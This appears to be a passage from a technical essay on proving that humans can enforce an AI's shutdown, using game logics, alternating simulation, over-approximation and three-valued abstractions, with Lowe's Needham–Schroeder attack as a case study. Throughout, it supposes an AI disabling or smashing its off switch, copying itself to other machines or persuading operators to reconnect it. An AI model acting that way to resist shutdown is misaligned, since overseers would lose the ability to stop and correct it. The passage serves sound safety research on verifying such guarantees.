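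Even when both players are aware of every move, A may suspect that B is unaware of the option of going down. If A assigns this a probability of p, and expects B to go down if and only if B is aware of that option, going across is worth 2(1 − p) to A on average. This is more than 1 only if p is below one half.

Halpern and Rêgo represent such situations with a set of games. One is the modeller's game, which describes what can really happen. The others describe the game as some player might see it, and a function specifies which game each player believes they are playing at each point. They define an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response in the game that player believes they are playing, and prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

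Halpern and Rêgo also cover players who suspect they have missed something. A country at war may believe that its enemy has some new technology without having any idea what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent whatever the enemy might do by adding a "virtual move" to that country's version of the game. The country then estimates the payoffs that would follow, much as a chess program stops searching at some depth and evaluates the position it has reached. The estimate may be bad, and the virtual move may not even correspond to a real one, but the estimate can still give the country a reason to seek peace.

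The same device is less useful in a proof. A rough estimate is often good enough for a player making a decision, but it can't support a claim about every possible move. Suppose we give the AI in *run* an extra move called "something we haven't thought of". We then have to decide where it leads. If we decide it leads to *off* whenever the humans press, [H]off remains true, but only because we assumed what we wanted to prove. If we allow it to lead anywhere, using one placeholder for each possible pattern of results, pressing no longer guarantees *off* and [H]off is false.

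Halpern and Rêgo's framework also assumes that the modeller is aware of every possible move and knows this, so the modeller's game never contains virtual moves. They keep the modeller's game correct even when they let the players hold completely false beliefs about the game. A person who models an advanced AI is more like one of those players, because their view of the game may be incomplete and they have no access to the modeller's version.

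### Searching for the missing moves

A list of the moves that the AI is aware of can leave out moves it might make, because agents that learn by trial and error can stumble on something new. The seekers presumably surfed by accident before they learned to do it on purpose. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) notes that players may be unaware of their own actions, but it rules out their taking such actions because it aims to model rational play.

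*MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) models this kind of discovery. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of a single agent that chooses among known actions in known states. The paper adds a special "explore" action, which may reveal an action that the agent didn't know it had. In a later application, *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), D(1, t) is the probability that the agent finds a remaining action on attempt t if all its earlier attempts have failed. Whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on these probabilities.

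The same mathematics applies to people who search for an AI's unlisted moves. Suppose one is left to find. If the chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1), which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, people who keep searching will eventually find it with probability 1. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², which falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16, they have a 50 per cent chance of never finding it. A long search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no moves are left, unless we know how good the searchers are at finding them. Their chance could be zero against a strongly uncontainable AI, since they might examine the right strategy and not see that it works.

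### From lists to bounds

These arguments make it hard to believe in a complete list of moves for a capable AI that acts in the world. But a guarantee doesn't necessarily need one. A *bound* on the effects of all the AI's moves, including those nobody has thought of, might be enough to prove [H]off. A model can allow everything within that bound.

Some bounds hold even against a much more capable opponent. Under the rules of tic-tac-toe, a person can guarantee a draw without knowing how the other player thinks. In hide-and-seek, hiders who had locked every box and ramp no longer had to anticipate new ways the seekers might use them, because the software didn't let the seekers unlock anything. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything.

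Yudkowsky replies that a bound depends on the rules of the domain, and we may not know them all. Strong uncontainability may mean that we can't easily put a low limit on what an AI could achieve. In *Advanced agent properties* he asks what would have happened if people in the 10th century had tried to set an upper limit on 20th-century technology. They might have said that no message could get from Rome to Baghdad in an hour, and that nobody could raise water uphill without a source of power. Only the second limit has held, but both would probably have seemed equally obvious at the time.

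That example shows only that some bounds fail. Whether to trust a particular bound depends on how well we know the rules behind it and whether we have worked out what they imply. The hide-and-seek designers wrote the rules themselves and still believed, wrongly, that seekers couldn't get into a fort once the ramps were locked. Yudkowsky's radio made from transistors would not require any new physics either. Failures like these come from not working out the consequences of known rules. More careful analysis could in principle prevent them, but not failures that come from rules nobody knows.

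A switch that cuts the power relies on the bound that a computer stops computing without electricity, which rests on very thoroughly tested physics. The guarantee also requires that the AI has no other source of power, no copy running elsewhere, and no way to persuade somebody to reconnect it. Engineers can inspect the wiring and the network, although they may miss something. Ruling out persuasion is hardest, because it requires a limit on what an AI could talk a person into, and nobody understands human psychology well enough to set one.

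## The view that the model should give the AI more moves than it has

To use a bound in a proof, a modeller can give the AI every move the bound permits, including many the real AI doesn't have. The result is an *over-approximation*, a model that allows everything the real AI can do and possibly more. Extra AI moves never help the humans, so if the humans can enforce *off* in this model, they can also enforce it against the real AI. The modeller doesn't have to think of everything the AI might try, but the result may not hold if the AI can do something the model rules out.

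But the earlier proof about extra moves compared two structures that differed only in those moves. A model and a real system also differ in their states. The single state *run* stands for many physical situations, which vary in what the AI is working on and who is sitting by the switch. To carry a guarantee over from the model to the system, we need a way to compare structures whose states and moves don't match one for one.

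### A game for comparing two structures

Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, introduced *alternating simulation* for such comparisons. Let M be the modeller's structure and W an accurate description of the real system, however large. The test for whether the humans' powers in M carry over to W is a game between two players, whom Demangeon, Dima and Varacca (2023), in *Observational Preorders for Alternating Transition Systems*, call Spoiler and Duplicator. Spoiler tries to show that the humans can do something in M that they can't do in W. Duplicator tries to match whatever Spoiler does. The game starts from one state in each structure, with the same propositions true in both, and each round has four steps:

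1. Spoiler chooses a move for the humans in M.
2. Duplicator chooses a move for the humans in W.
3. Spoiler chooses a move for the AI in W, which fixes the next state there.
4. Duplicator chooses a move for the AI in M, which fixes the next state there.

If the same propositions are true in the two new states, the next round starts from them. If not, Spoiler wins. Duplicator wins if the game goes on forever. There is an alternating simulation from M to W if Duplicator has a winning strategy.

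Suppose M is the switch example with "disable" and W is the original version, where the AI can only work or idle. If Spoiler presses in M, Duplicator presses in W. Whichever AI move Spoiler then picks in W, the next state is *off*. Duplicator lets the AI work in M, which also leads to *off*, so the states match. Duplicator can also answer "wait", so the simulation exists and the humans' powers in M carry over to W.

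With the two structures swapped, Spoiler presses in the version without "disable". Whatever Duplicator chooses for the humans in the other version, Spoiler answers with "disable", which leads to *locked*. Duplicator then needs an AI move that leads from a press to a state where the AI is still running, but the version without "disable" has none. Spoiler wins, as expected, since [H]off is true in one version and false in the other.

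Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, write the condition in terms of moves. A relation R between the states of M and the states of W is an alternating simulation if, whenever R relates q to r, the same propositions are true in both and

for every human move a at q, there is a human move a′ at r, such that for every AI move b′ at r, there is an AI move b at q, such that R relates δ(q, a, b) to δ′(r, a′, b′).

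The four quantifiers correspond to the four steps of a round. *Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (2019) gives an equivalent version that uses the set of next states still possible after one player chooses a move, which is a row of the tables above. For every row in M there must be a row in W in which each state has a counterpart in M's row. W's row can leave out outcomes in M's row, but it can't add any.

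### What carries over

The one-step case has a short proof. Suppose that R relates q to r, and that [H]p is true at q for some proposition p. Then the humans have a move a at q such that p holds in δ(q, a, b) for every AI move b. By the condition on R, they also have a move a′ at r such that, for every AI move b′ at r, there is an AI move b at q for which R relates δ(q, a, b) to δ′(r, a′, b′). Since p holds in the first of these states and related states agree on all propositions, p holds in the second. This is true for every b′, so a′ guarantees p, and [H]p is true at r.

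For goals that take longer, the humans in W can copy a strategy from M. At each step they look up the strategy's move in M, make the matching move in W, and continue from the state of M that corresponds to the resulting state. Alur and colleagues prove that every run this produces matches some run in M that follows the original strategy.

Their main theorem also covers the converse, for ATL formulas that mention no coalition's strategies except H's and use "not" only directly in front of propositions. An alternating simulation for H from M to W exists exactly when every such formula that is true in M is also true in W. The restriction on "not" matters because a claim that the humans *can't* enforce something might be true in M only because of AI moves that the modeller made up. If the simulation fails in a finite structure, Spoiler can win within some fixed number of rounds, and one can build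 a formula with that many nested steps that is true in M and false in W.

Some guarantees can carry over even when a simulation fails. Demangeon and colleagues compare two systems with possible results p, q and r. In the first, the opponent moves first and either settles on p or lets the agent choose between q and r. In the second, the agent first picks q or r, and the opponent then chooses between that result and p. In both systems, the agent can enforce "p or q" and "p or r", but nothing stronger. Yet there is no alternating simulation from the first system to the second. In the first, the agent sees what the opponent does before choosing, and a formula with nested strategies can express this advantage. The advantage may not matter if we only want to know whether the AI ends up off.

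Computers can check for alternating simulation between two finite structures in polynomial time. But somebody has to write both structures down, and nobody can write down W for an AI acting in the world. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a modeller must argue for a match in M for each AI move in W, whether or not anybody can describe the move.

### Which way to approximate

Any error in M must overstate what the AI can do or understate what the humans can do. M may give the AI moves it lacks, but it must include every effect the AI can have. Human moves can be left out, but each one in M must have a counterpart in W that works at least as well. If M lets the operators cut power to the whole building, but nobody there has the key to the electrical room, a proof that relies on that move does not apply to W, however many extra moves M gives the AI.

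Alur and colleagues also show that a simulation for a coalition doesn't imply one for a smaller coalition, because the powers it preserves may need every member's cooperation. If the AI might win over any one of three operators, the modeller has to prove the guarantee for every pair of operators.

The standing guarantee is that the humans can enforce *off* in the next step whenever the AI is running. This guarantee needs more than a simulation for H to carry over from the model to the system, because it covers every state that anybody's moves could lead to, including the humans' own. Suppose an operator could smash the switch, taking the system from *run* to *locked*, and the model omits this move. There is still an alternating simulation for H, since an extra option takes no power away from the humans, but the guarantee is true in the model and false in the system. It carries over if the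 same relation is also a simulation for the empty coalition, which requires the model to include everything the humans might do to break the guarantee. One solution is to give each agent both moves it might have and moves it certainly has, as Ball and Kupferman (2006) do in *An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems*.

Alternating simulation also avoids a mistake that Alur and colleagues found in older ways of comparing a component with its specification. Those methods checked whether the specification allowed everything the component did, so a component could pass by constraining its environment, for example by refusing some inputs, which left fewer behaviours to check. If the original switch model is the specification, and the real AI ignores the button and stays in *run* for ever, the AI passes the older test because the specification allows the step from *run* to *run*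 when the humans wait. The AI fails alternating simulation because Spoiler can press the button in the specification. The real system stays in *run* whatever the humans do, and Duplicator has no AI move that leads from a press to *run*.

### Havoc on the off switch

The extreme over-approximation is *havoc*, in which the AI may make any choice that the model can express. (Engineers can also apply it to the output of AI software.) In the switch example, the AI then has all nine responses to the humans' choice that the earlier table listed for *run*. The rows for pressing and waiting both contain *off*, *run* and *locked*. The humans can enforce only that the system will be in some state or other. For each state, the AI has a response that leads there whatever the humans do, so it can enforce any state and is, in Pauly's terms, the dictator.

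Adding the constraint that pressing always leads to *off* determines what happens if the humans press but not if they wait, so three of the nine responses remain. The row for pressing again contains only *off*, and [H]off is true. The table shows the effect of this constraint and of another, that the system never enters *locked*.

| Constraint on what can happen from *run* | Responses left | [H]off | Standing guarantee |
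|---|---|---|---|
| None (havoc) | 9 | false | false |
| The system never enters *locked* | 4 | false | false |
| Pressing always leads to *off* | 3 | true | false |
| Both constraints | 2 | true | true |

With only the constraint on pressing, the AI can still cut the wire slowly while the humans wait, so the standing guarantee fails. The table also constrains the AI by assuming that *off* leads back to itself, which means the AI can't restart itself.

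A proof of this kind covers many possible AIs at once. Of the 511 selections of responses that an AI might have, 13 make [H]off true. Pressing always leads to *off* in seven of these and waiting always does in seven, with one selection in both groups. Checking the model with three responses covers all seven selections in which pressing always leads to *off*, so we don't need to know which of them describes our AI.

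But the check doesn't show that our AI is among the seven. The constraint that pressing always leads to *off* is practically the same claim as [H]off, except that it also names the winning move. In a one-step example like this, the logic adds nothing to the constraint that the modeller put in, so our confidence in the guarantee has to come entirely from whatever reason we have to believe the constraint.

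The reason for removing a response has to be a fact about the world. Suppose that the button physically pulls a plug, and that no motor, circuit or person under the AI's influence can reach the button, the plug or the cable. Then pressing the button has the same effect whatever the AI writes or computes, including anything nobody has thought of. An engineer can inspect the plug without knowing anything about the AI's plans. If the button instead sends a message asking the AI's own program to shut down, the modeller has no such reason and should leave all nine responses in. Training the AI to respect the button doesn't justify removing any either, since training affects what the AI chooses rather than what it can do.

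The second constraint must be justified separately, because a switch that works when somebody presses it could still have a cable that the AI can damage overnight.

### Outcomes the model has no name for

Havoc covers only results that the model can express. In the model, even an AI with all nine responses can't copy itself to another machine, because no state represents that result. The usual remedy is to add a *catch-all state*, here called *other*, which stands for every outcome without a state of its own.

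If pressing always leads to *off*, four of the 16 responses possible with a fourth state remain, and [H]off is true, much as before. But in the three-state model, the modeller ruled out the escaped copy by having no state for it, perhaps without noticing. With the fourth state, someone has to claim explicitly that pressing never leads to *other* and give a reason, such as the lack of any network connection.

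The modeller must also decide which propositions are true in *other*. The safe choice is to treat every proposition the humans want to be true as false there, so that no guarantee can rely on an outcome nobody has described. This doesn't quite fit the original definition of alternating simulation, which requires related states to agree on every proposition. Under that definition, the model would need a separate catch-all state for each combination of truth values, so *running* and *off* would require four.

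The version that Demangeon and colleagues use needs only one. They put the possible observations of a state in an order, and require the state in the second system to rank at least as high as the matching state in the first. If *other* has the lowest rank and leads only to itself, it can stand for any real state and anything that happens afterwards. Guarantees then carry over as long as a better observation than expected can't make their goals fail.

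A model whose only state is *other* would be correct about every possible AI, but in it the humans could enforce only goals that no course of events could violate. Any more useful result depends on the named states and on reasons to think the AI can't get from them to *other*.

### An attacker defined by rules

Researchers in computer security have long proved guarantees against an adversary whose moves nobody has listed. They study protocols, short exchanges of messages that let two computers, for example, establish that they are talking to each other. Dolev and Yao (1983) distinguished a passive eavesdropper, who only listens, from an active saboteur, who may impersonate users or alter messages. The field's standard adversary, the Dolev–Yao attacker, is named after them. As *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes it, all messages between honest users pass through this attacker,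 who can read, alter and redirect them. The attacker can decrypt a message only with the right key.

Real attackers rarely control a whole network, so this is an over-approximation. It also gives the attacker infinitely many possible messages to send. Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, defines them all with five rules:

- the attacker can produce any message it has seen;
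- if it can produce two messages, it can produce the two joined together;
- if it can produce a joined message, it can produce each part;
- if it can produce a message and a key, it can produce the message encrypted with that key;
- if it can produce an encrypted message and the key that decrypts it, it can produce the contents.

The attacker's options are all the messages it can produce by applying the rules any number of times, which mathematicians call the *closure*, under these rules, of what it has seen. A proof about all these messages needs to consider only the five ways of making a new one. Lowe uses this method to show, for instance, that if the attacker can produce a message containing a secret but can't produce the secret itself, the secret must be inside some encrypted part of a message that the attacker has seen and can't decrypt. He doesn't need to know what the attacker is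 trying to do or which messages it would think of sending.

The rules also limit what the attacker can do. The attacker can't guess a *nonce*, a random number that a user makes up for a single run of a protocol, because nonces can be so long that guessing one is hopeless. The attacker can't break the encryption because, as Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, no protocol could be secure against an attacker that could, and researchers want to find attacks that get around encryption.

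### Lowe's attack

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, published in 1978, shows what happens when the adversary has too few moves. In this kind of encryption, everybody can encrypt a message for Bob with his public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. Leaving aside how the users obtain each other's keys, the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob a nonce and her name, encrypted for Bob.
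2. Bob sends back Alice's nonce and a nonce of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's nonce and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each seems to have proof that the other is taking part. The protocol appeared secure for 17 years, and somebody published a proof that it was correct. Then *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) described how an intruder could impersonate Alice.

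The attack starts when Alice opens an ordinary session with the intruder, who is a legitimate user of the network. She sends the intruder her nonce and her name. The intruder decrypts this message, encrypts it again for Bob, and sends it to him as if it came from Alice. Bob replies with Alice's nonce and his own, encrypted for Alice. The intruder can't read this reply, but forwards it to Alice, who takes it for the intruder's reply because it contains her nonce. She decrypts it and returns Bob's nonce, encrypted for the intruder. The intruder decrypts the nonce and sends it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, the intruder can then tell him to transfer money out of Alice's account.

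Every step of the attack is either a normal part of the protocol or an application of the five rules. In the later paper, Lowe gave the protocol and the intruder to FDR, a model checker, which found the attack by itself. FDR also confirmed that the protocol reliably identifies Bob to Alice, so the flaw affects only the identification of Alice to Bob.

Earlier analysis had left out the possibility that the intruder might take part under its own name. Paulson points out that Needham and Schroeder had stated their assumptions clearly. Their intruder could put a computer on every communication path and could copy, alter or replay messages, but was not one of the users. Lowe's attack is impossible under those assumptions, and Paulson reports that Needham was annoyed when people called his protocol broken. In his view, the protocol did what its designers had set out to do. That is a fair defence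 of the original claim, but the guarantee did not apply to a bank with a dishonest customer.

The missing move was already known in general. Thirteen years before Lowe's paper, Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) had written that a saboteur may be a legitimate user who starts runs of the protocol to exploit other users' responses. People still didn't see what this type of move did to this protocol. Defining the adversary by rules helps because a computer can then work out consequences that people miss.

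Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice can tell it didn't come from the intruder. FDR found no attack on the new version with one Alice, one Bob and one run each. Lowe then proved by hand that if there were an attack on a system of any size, there would be one on this small system.

A short set of rules can still be incomplete. Paulson proved that a version of one protocol was correct. The protocol let any number of users identify one another, and it hid its keys with exclusive-or, a simple operation on bits. Paulson had no means of reasoning about exclusive-or, so his version used ordinary encryption instead. The real protocol was completely broken, and any user who cheated could get all the keys from that run. In effect, the real attacker had a sixth rule that the model left out. Even so, five rules are far easier to check for omissions than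 an endless list of messages.

Rules about messages would also leave out some actions. Paulson recalls Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency, telling him never to forget burglary, bribery and blackmail. Paulson considers these irrelevant to cryptographic protocols, which is right for a proof about messages. But they would matter a great deal for an AI that can talk to the people who guard its switch.

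### Too weak to prove anything?

The obvious objection is that [H]off may be false in an over-approximation only because of moves that the real AI doesn't have, in which case the humans can still switch it off. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) describes the same difficulty in planning against an adversary, where a model can be too coarse to leave any winning strategy or too detailed for anyone to compute one.

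Merging states is enough to cause this. Suppose that the AI runs on one of two servers and can't change servers within a step, and that the humans can see which server it is on and cut the power to that server. Then they can always turn the AI off. But if the model uses the single state *run* for both servers, it no longer records which one the AI is on, and the effect of cutting power to server 1 depends on that. An over-approximation therefore has to let the AI choose the effect. The result is the earlier table with two power lines, in which [H]off is false.

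Protocol researchers have had this problem too. Paulson complains of "attacks" that exist only because a model ignored message types and so let an attacker put two nonces in a field that holds one. At one conference, a student presented an attack that put random data in the date and time field, which any real system would have rejected. A database for testing verification tools had already accepted the attack.

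The reply is that a modeller can start with havoc and add constraints one at a time, as they turn out to be necessary. Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar automate such a procedure in *Counterexample-guided Control*. It starts with a coarse model and tries to prove the guarantee. If the proof fails, a counterexample describes how the other side could win. The procedure checks whether this could happen in the detailed system. If it couldn't, the counterexample is *spurious*, and the procedure uses it to refine the model before trying again. In the two-server example, the counterexample is that the humans cut power to server 1 while the AI is on server 2. Humans who can see where the AI is would never do that, so the modeller splits *run* into two states, and [H]off becomes true in both.

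One constraint can remove infinitely many counterexamples. Suppose that pressing the switch cuts the mains, but a battery then takes over. Under havoc, the AI could stay on battery power for any number of steps, and ruling out each number separately would never end. It is enough to add that the charge falls by at least a fixed amount at each step and that the AI has no other source of power. The humans can then enforce that the AI eventually goes off, though not that it goes off in the next step. The logic adds something here, since this conclusion follows from facts about the switch and the battery and wasn't itself one of the constraints.

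This procedure also makes oversights less dangerous, because if a modeller who starts from havoc forgets a constraint, the proof fails and the counterexample shows where to look. When a modeller lists moves instead and forgets one, the proof may succeed when it shouldn't. The dangerous error when starting from havoc is adding a constraint that isn't true.

That error is most likely when somebody has to decide whether a counterexample is spurious. The automated procedure can check the counterexample against a detailed description of the system, but for an AI in the physical world people have to judge for themselves. An engineer who can't see how the AI could keep running after the battery is flat may add a constraint to rule out a counterexample in which it does. If that is the only reason for the constraint, the model is again limited to moves that people can think of. To justify it, the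 engineer needs evidence about the power supply, such as an inspection that found no other cable leading into the room.

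## Abstract models that mark which moves are certain and which are only possible

Giving the AI extra moves in the model is safe when we want to prove that the humans can enforce something, but not when we want to prove that the AI can. Suppose the operators want to be able to switch the AI off, and also want it to be able to save its work while they leave it running. To prove that they can switch it off, we must include every move the AI might have. To prove that it can save its work, we must include only moves it certainly has, because otherwise the proof might rely on a move the AI doesn't have. A single list of moves works for both proofs only if the modeller knows exactly what the AI can do.

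Many useful claims need both a lower and an upper limit on what agents can do. A rule that two operators can restart the AI together, but neither can do it alone, needs a lower limit for the pair and an upper limit for each operator. The standing guarantee that the humans can enforce *off* whenever the AI is running needs both limits for the same people, because they must be able to press the switch but not smash it.

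*Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) handles such claims by keeping two sets of moves for each player, *may moves* that the player possibly has and *must moves* that the player certainly has. Alternating simulation preserves only a restricted class of formulas, but this method preserves all formulas, including those that nest claims about one side inside claims about the other.

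### May moves and must moves

Each state of an abstract model stands for a group of states in a more detailed model. De Alfaro and colleagues work with turn-based games, in which each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses what happens next. That player has a may move from one abstract state to another if at least one detailed state in the first group has a move into the second group, and a must move if every detailed state in the first group has one.

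The target of a must move can be a set of several abstract states. Suppose the AI runs on one of two servers, and each server can save only to its own disk. If one abstract state covers both servers, the AI has no must move from it to "saved on disk 1", which it can't reach from server 2, or to "saved on disk 2", which it can't reach from server 1. But it can always reach one of the two, so it has a must move to the set containing both. If must moves could only have single targets, we couldn't use this model to prove that the AI can save its work. A player who makes a must move to a set has to accept any state in it, as if somebody else made the final choice.

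De Alfaro and colleagues give the example of a program that stores three whole numbers, x, y and z, and copies z into x. The abstract state records only whether x is odd, whether y is positive and whether z is negative. When all three are true, the program may go to a state where x is odd or to one where x is even, because the abstract state doesn't record whether z is odd. There is no must move to either state alone, but there is one to the pair, which shows that the program leaves y and z unchanged.

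### True, false and unknown

In an abstract model, a formula can be true, false or unknown. A proposition is true in an abstract state if it holds in every detailed state grouped into that abstract state, false if it holds in none of them, and otherwise unknown. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. "Or" gives true if either part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise unknown.

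The more complicated rule is for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ, which means that the players in A can force φ to hold in the next state. (De Alfaro and colleagues leave out the circle.) It has one condition for being certainly true and a weaker one for being possibly true, and both depend on whose turn it is:

| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ is | if a player in A moves | if a player outside A moves |
|---|---|---|
| certainly true | when some must move leads only to states where φ is certainly true | when every may move leads to a state where φ is certainly true |
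| possibly true | when some may move leads to a state where φ is possibly true | when every must move has a target set that includes a state where φ is possibly true |

The formula is true if it is certainly true, false if it is not possibly true, and unknown if it is possibly but not certainly true. So a proof that A can force φ relies only on moves that A certainly has, and allows for every move that the other side might have. A disproof allows for every move that A might have, and relies only on moves that the other side certainly has.

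### The switch when the AI may be able to disable it

Suppose a maintenance robot can reach the wire behind the off switch. In some of the physical situations that *run* stands for, the robot is plugged in and the AI controls it, while in others it is unplugged. "Disable" is therefore a may move but not a must move. Working and idling are both may and must moves.

The example becomes turn-based if the humans choose first and the AI responds. This does not affect whether [H]off is true, because [H]off already had to hold against an AI that knew what the humans would choose.

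If the humans press, the AI has may moves to *off* and *locked* but a must move only to *off*, so *off* is possible but not certain. If they wait, the AI's only must move is to *run*, which rules out waiting as a way to ensure *off*. Pressing possibly works and neither choice certainly works, so [H]off is unknown.

The table compares this model with one that leaves out "disable" and one in which the AI certainly has it. [AI] means the AI can enforce the result on its own.

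| Claim in *run* | "Disable" is absent | "Disable" is only a may move | "Disable" is a must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| [H]off | true | unknown | false |
| [H](off or locked) | true | true | true |
| [AI]locked | false | unknown | true |
| [AI]off | false | false | false |

An ordinary over-approximation would include "disable", which would make [H]off false and [AI]locked true, as the last column shows. Both answers would be wrong for an AI whose robot is unplugged. With may and must moves, the modeller gets a definite answer only when that answer doesn't depend on the robot.

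However, a modeller who never thought of the robot would get the answers in the first column. [H]off is unknown only if somebody has added "disable" to the model as a may move. The third value can represent a doubt the modeller has, but a modeller has no doubt about a move they never thought to list, and so sees "true".

One could avoid this by making all nine responses from the earlier table may moves, with working and idling as the only must moves. This adds a lower limit to havoc. [H]off is unknown again, as are most interesting claims. But "the humans can enforce *locked*" is false, because the AI can always work, which never leads to *locked*. This holds whatever else the AI can do, as long as the model includes everything the humans might do, such as smashing the switch.

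### What more detail can change

As de Alfaro and colleagues define it, a model becomes more refined when either player loses may moves or gains must moves. They prove that refinement preserves the truth value of every formula already known to be true or false, so only unknown answers can change. If an engineer finds that the robot has no power supply in any of the situations, the modeller can delete "disable", and [H]off becomes true. If the robot turns out always to be plugged in, "disable" becomes a must move and [H]off becomes false.

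Ordinary two-valued abstractions don't have this stability, since adding detail can make a true answer false or a false one true. In *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) study how adding detail changes the answers for formulas of CTL, the older logic without coalitions. They add operators for "in some refinement" and "in all refinements", and give upper and lower bounds on the logical principles that these operators obey.

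De Alfaro and colleagues also show that, for a wide class of goals about infinite runs, either one side certainly has a winning strategy, the other side certainly has a strategy to stop it from winning, or each side may have such a strategy. In the last case, more detail could settle the matter in favour of either side.

A formula can be unknown even if it is true of every actual AI. For example, if [H]off is unknown, then "[H]off or not [H]off" is also unknown, because both of its parts are. The rules work out a formula's value only from the values of its parts, so they can miss a connection between the parts.

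Checking a model with three truth values takes little more computation than checking one with two. De Alfaro and colleagues convert an abstract game into an ordinary one of about the same size, and then need at most two ordinary checks, one for the formula and one for its negation. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues extend ATL to much larger sets of truth values in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), and find that the computation needed grows only linearly with the number of values. They use an extra value, for example, to represent conflicting evidence. If one inspector reports that the robot is plugged in and another reports that it isn't, a modeller could mark that fact "inconsistent" and still check the model.

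### Finite proofs about infinite systems

A finite abstract model can be enough to prove something about an AI, even if the AI has infinitely many detailed states. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that if a safety formula is true in some state of an infinite turn-based game, it is also true in some finite abstract game. Safety formulas roughly require that nothing ever goes wrong. The standing guarantee is a safety formula because it requires the humans to keep their power to enforce *off* at every step.

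The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the finite model. The proof groups two detailed states together if every part of the formula has the same truth value in both. For the standing guarantee, this requires knowing in which states the humans can enforce *off*, which is already enough to determine whether the guarantee holds.

Goals that only have to be met eventually are harder to prove. In the example of the AI that runs on battery power after the humans cut the mains, the battery has infinitely many possible charges if the model sets no upper limit. Any finite abstract model has to put these charges into finitely many groups. A battery that starts with enough charge will be in the same group twice as it drains, so the abstract model contains a loop in which the AI may stay on forever. We therefore can't use the abstract model to prove that the humans can eventually turn the AI off,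 even though they can.

Dams and Namjoshi (2004) found that existing methods had similar gaps for ordinary programs, and proposed a type of abstract model without them. According to de Alfaro and colleagues, adding fairness constraints is enough to extend their finiteness theorem to every formula of the logic, at least for systems without opposing players. A fairness constraint rules out certain infinite runs, which here would be those where the charge keeps falling for ever.

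### When everybody moves at once

De Alfaro and colleagues note that their ideas work for turn-based games with more than two players but don't apply directly to concurrent games. Letting the humans choose first was harmless for [H]off, but it can exaggerate what the AI can do. In the example with two power lines, the AI can enforce *run* only if it sees which line the humans cut.

Ball and Kupferman extended the approach to concurrent games in 2006 and added a procedure that refines the model when a formula has an unknown truth value. They compare more and less abstract models relative to a chosen set of agents. For models that track a fixed set of predicates, they show how a theorem prover can automate the reasoning.

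Researchers disagree about when such a model should make ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ψ false. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, describe earlier methods, including Ball and Kupferman's, as requiring the other agents to have a strategy that defeats ψ. If this means a single strategy that works whatever the humans do, then [H]off would be unknown in the example of the two power lines, because the humans can't enforce *off* and the AI can't enforce *run*. It would be unknown even though the modeller knows every move and result. Their own method instead bases falsity on the limits of what H itself can do.

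A later version by Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, has a similar definition. Strategy logic can express everything that ATL can, and more, because its formulas can name strategies and assign them to agents. When we apply its three-valued rules to [H]p, where p is a proposition, we get these conditions:

- [H]p is true if the humans have a must move such that, for every may move of the AI, p is true in every next state that may follow;
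- [H]p is false if, for every may move of the humans, the AI has a must move such that p is false in some next state that must be possible;
- otherwise [H]p is unknown.

For the two power lines, these conditions make [H]off false, because whichever line the humans cut, the AI certainly has the move of using the other. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that a model with no uncertainty gives the same answers as ordinary strategy logic, and that any true or false answer in an abstract model is correct for the detailed model it abstracts.

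### An experiment with a scheduler

The 2023 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues also reports an experiment in which several processes compete for a computer's processor and an arbiter decides which of them can use it. The researchers checked that no two processes ever hold the processor at the same time, whatever strategies the processes and the arbiter follow. They made the abstract model by merging all the states in which at least one process is waiting. They ran the checks on a laptop-class processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and stopped any check that reached three hours. The times below come from one of the two versions of the model checker they used, and the other gave similar results.

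| Processes | Full model: states | Full model: transitions | Full model: time to check | Abstract model: states | Abstract model: must / may transitions | Time to build abstract model | Time to check abstract model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 40 | 0.48 s | 5 | 16 / 18 | 0.01 s | 0.10 s |
| 3 | 21 | 232 | 3,726 s | 6 | 24 / 27 | 0.03 s | 0.12 s |
| 4 | 49 | 1,376 | over 3 hours | 7 | 34 / 38 | 0.10 s | 0.24 s |
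| 9 | 2,817 | 5,903,872 | over 3 hours | 12 | 114 / 123 | 1,087 s | 29 s |

A model with 49 states is tiny, so the difficulty presumably comes mostly from strategy logic itself. In the worst case, its checking time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Merging states helped a great deal, but the program has to build the full model first, and with ten processes that model no longer fitted into memory.

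The property they checked is also easy for this method. It has to hold for all strategies of all agents, so proving it requires only may moves, and an ordinary over-approximation would have been enough. But they also tried 10,000 randomly generated formulas on the same scheduler and got a definite answer for 83 per cent of them. This suggests that the abstract model keeps a good deal of useful information, although random formulas may not resemble the guarantees people want.

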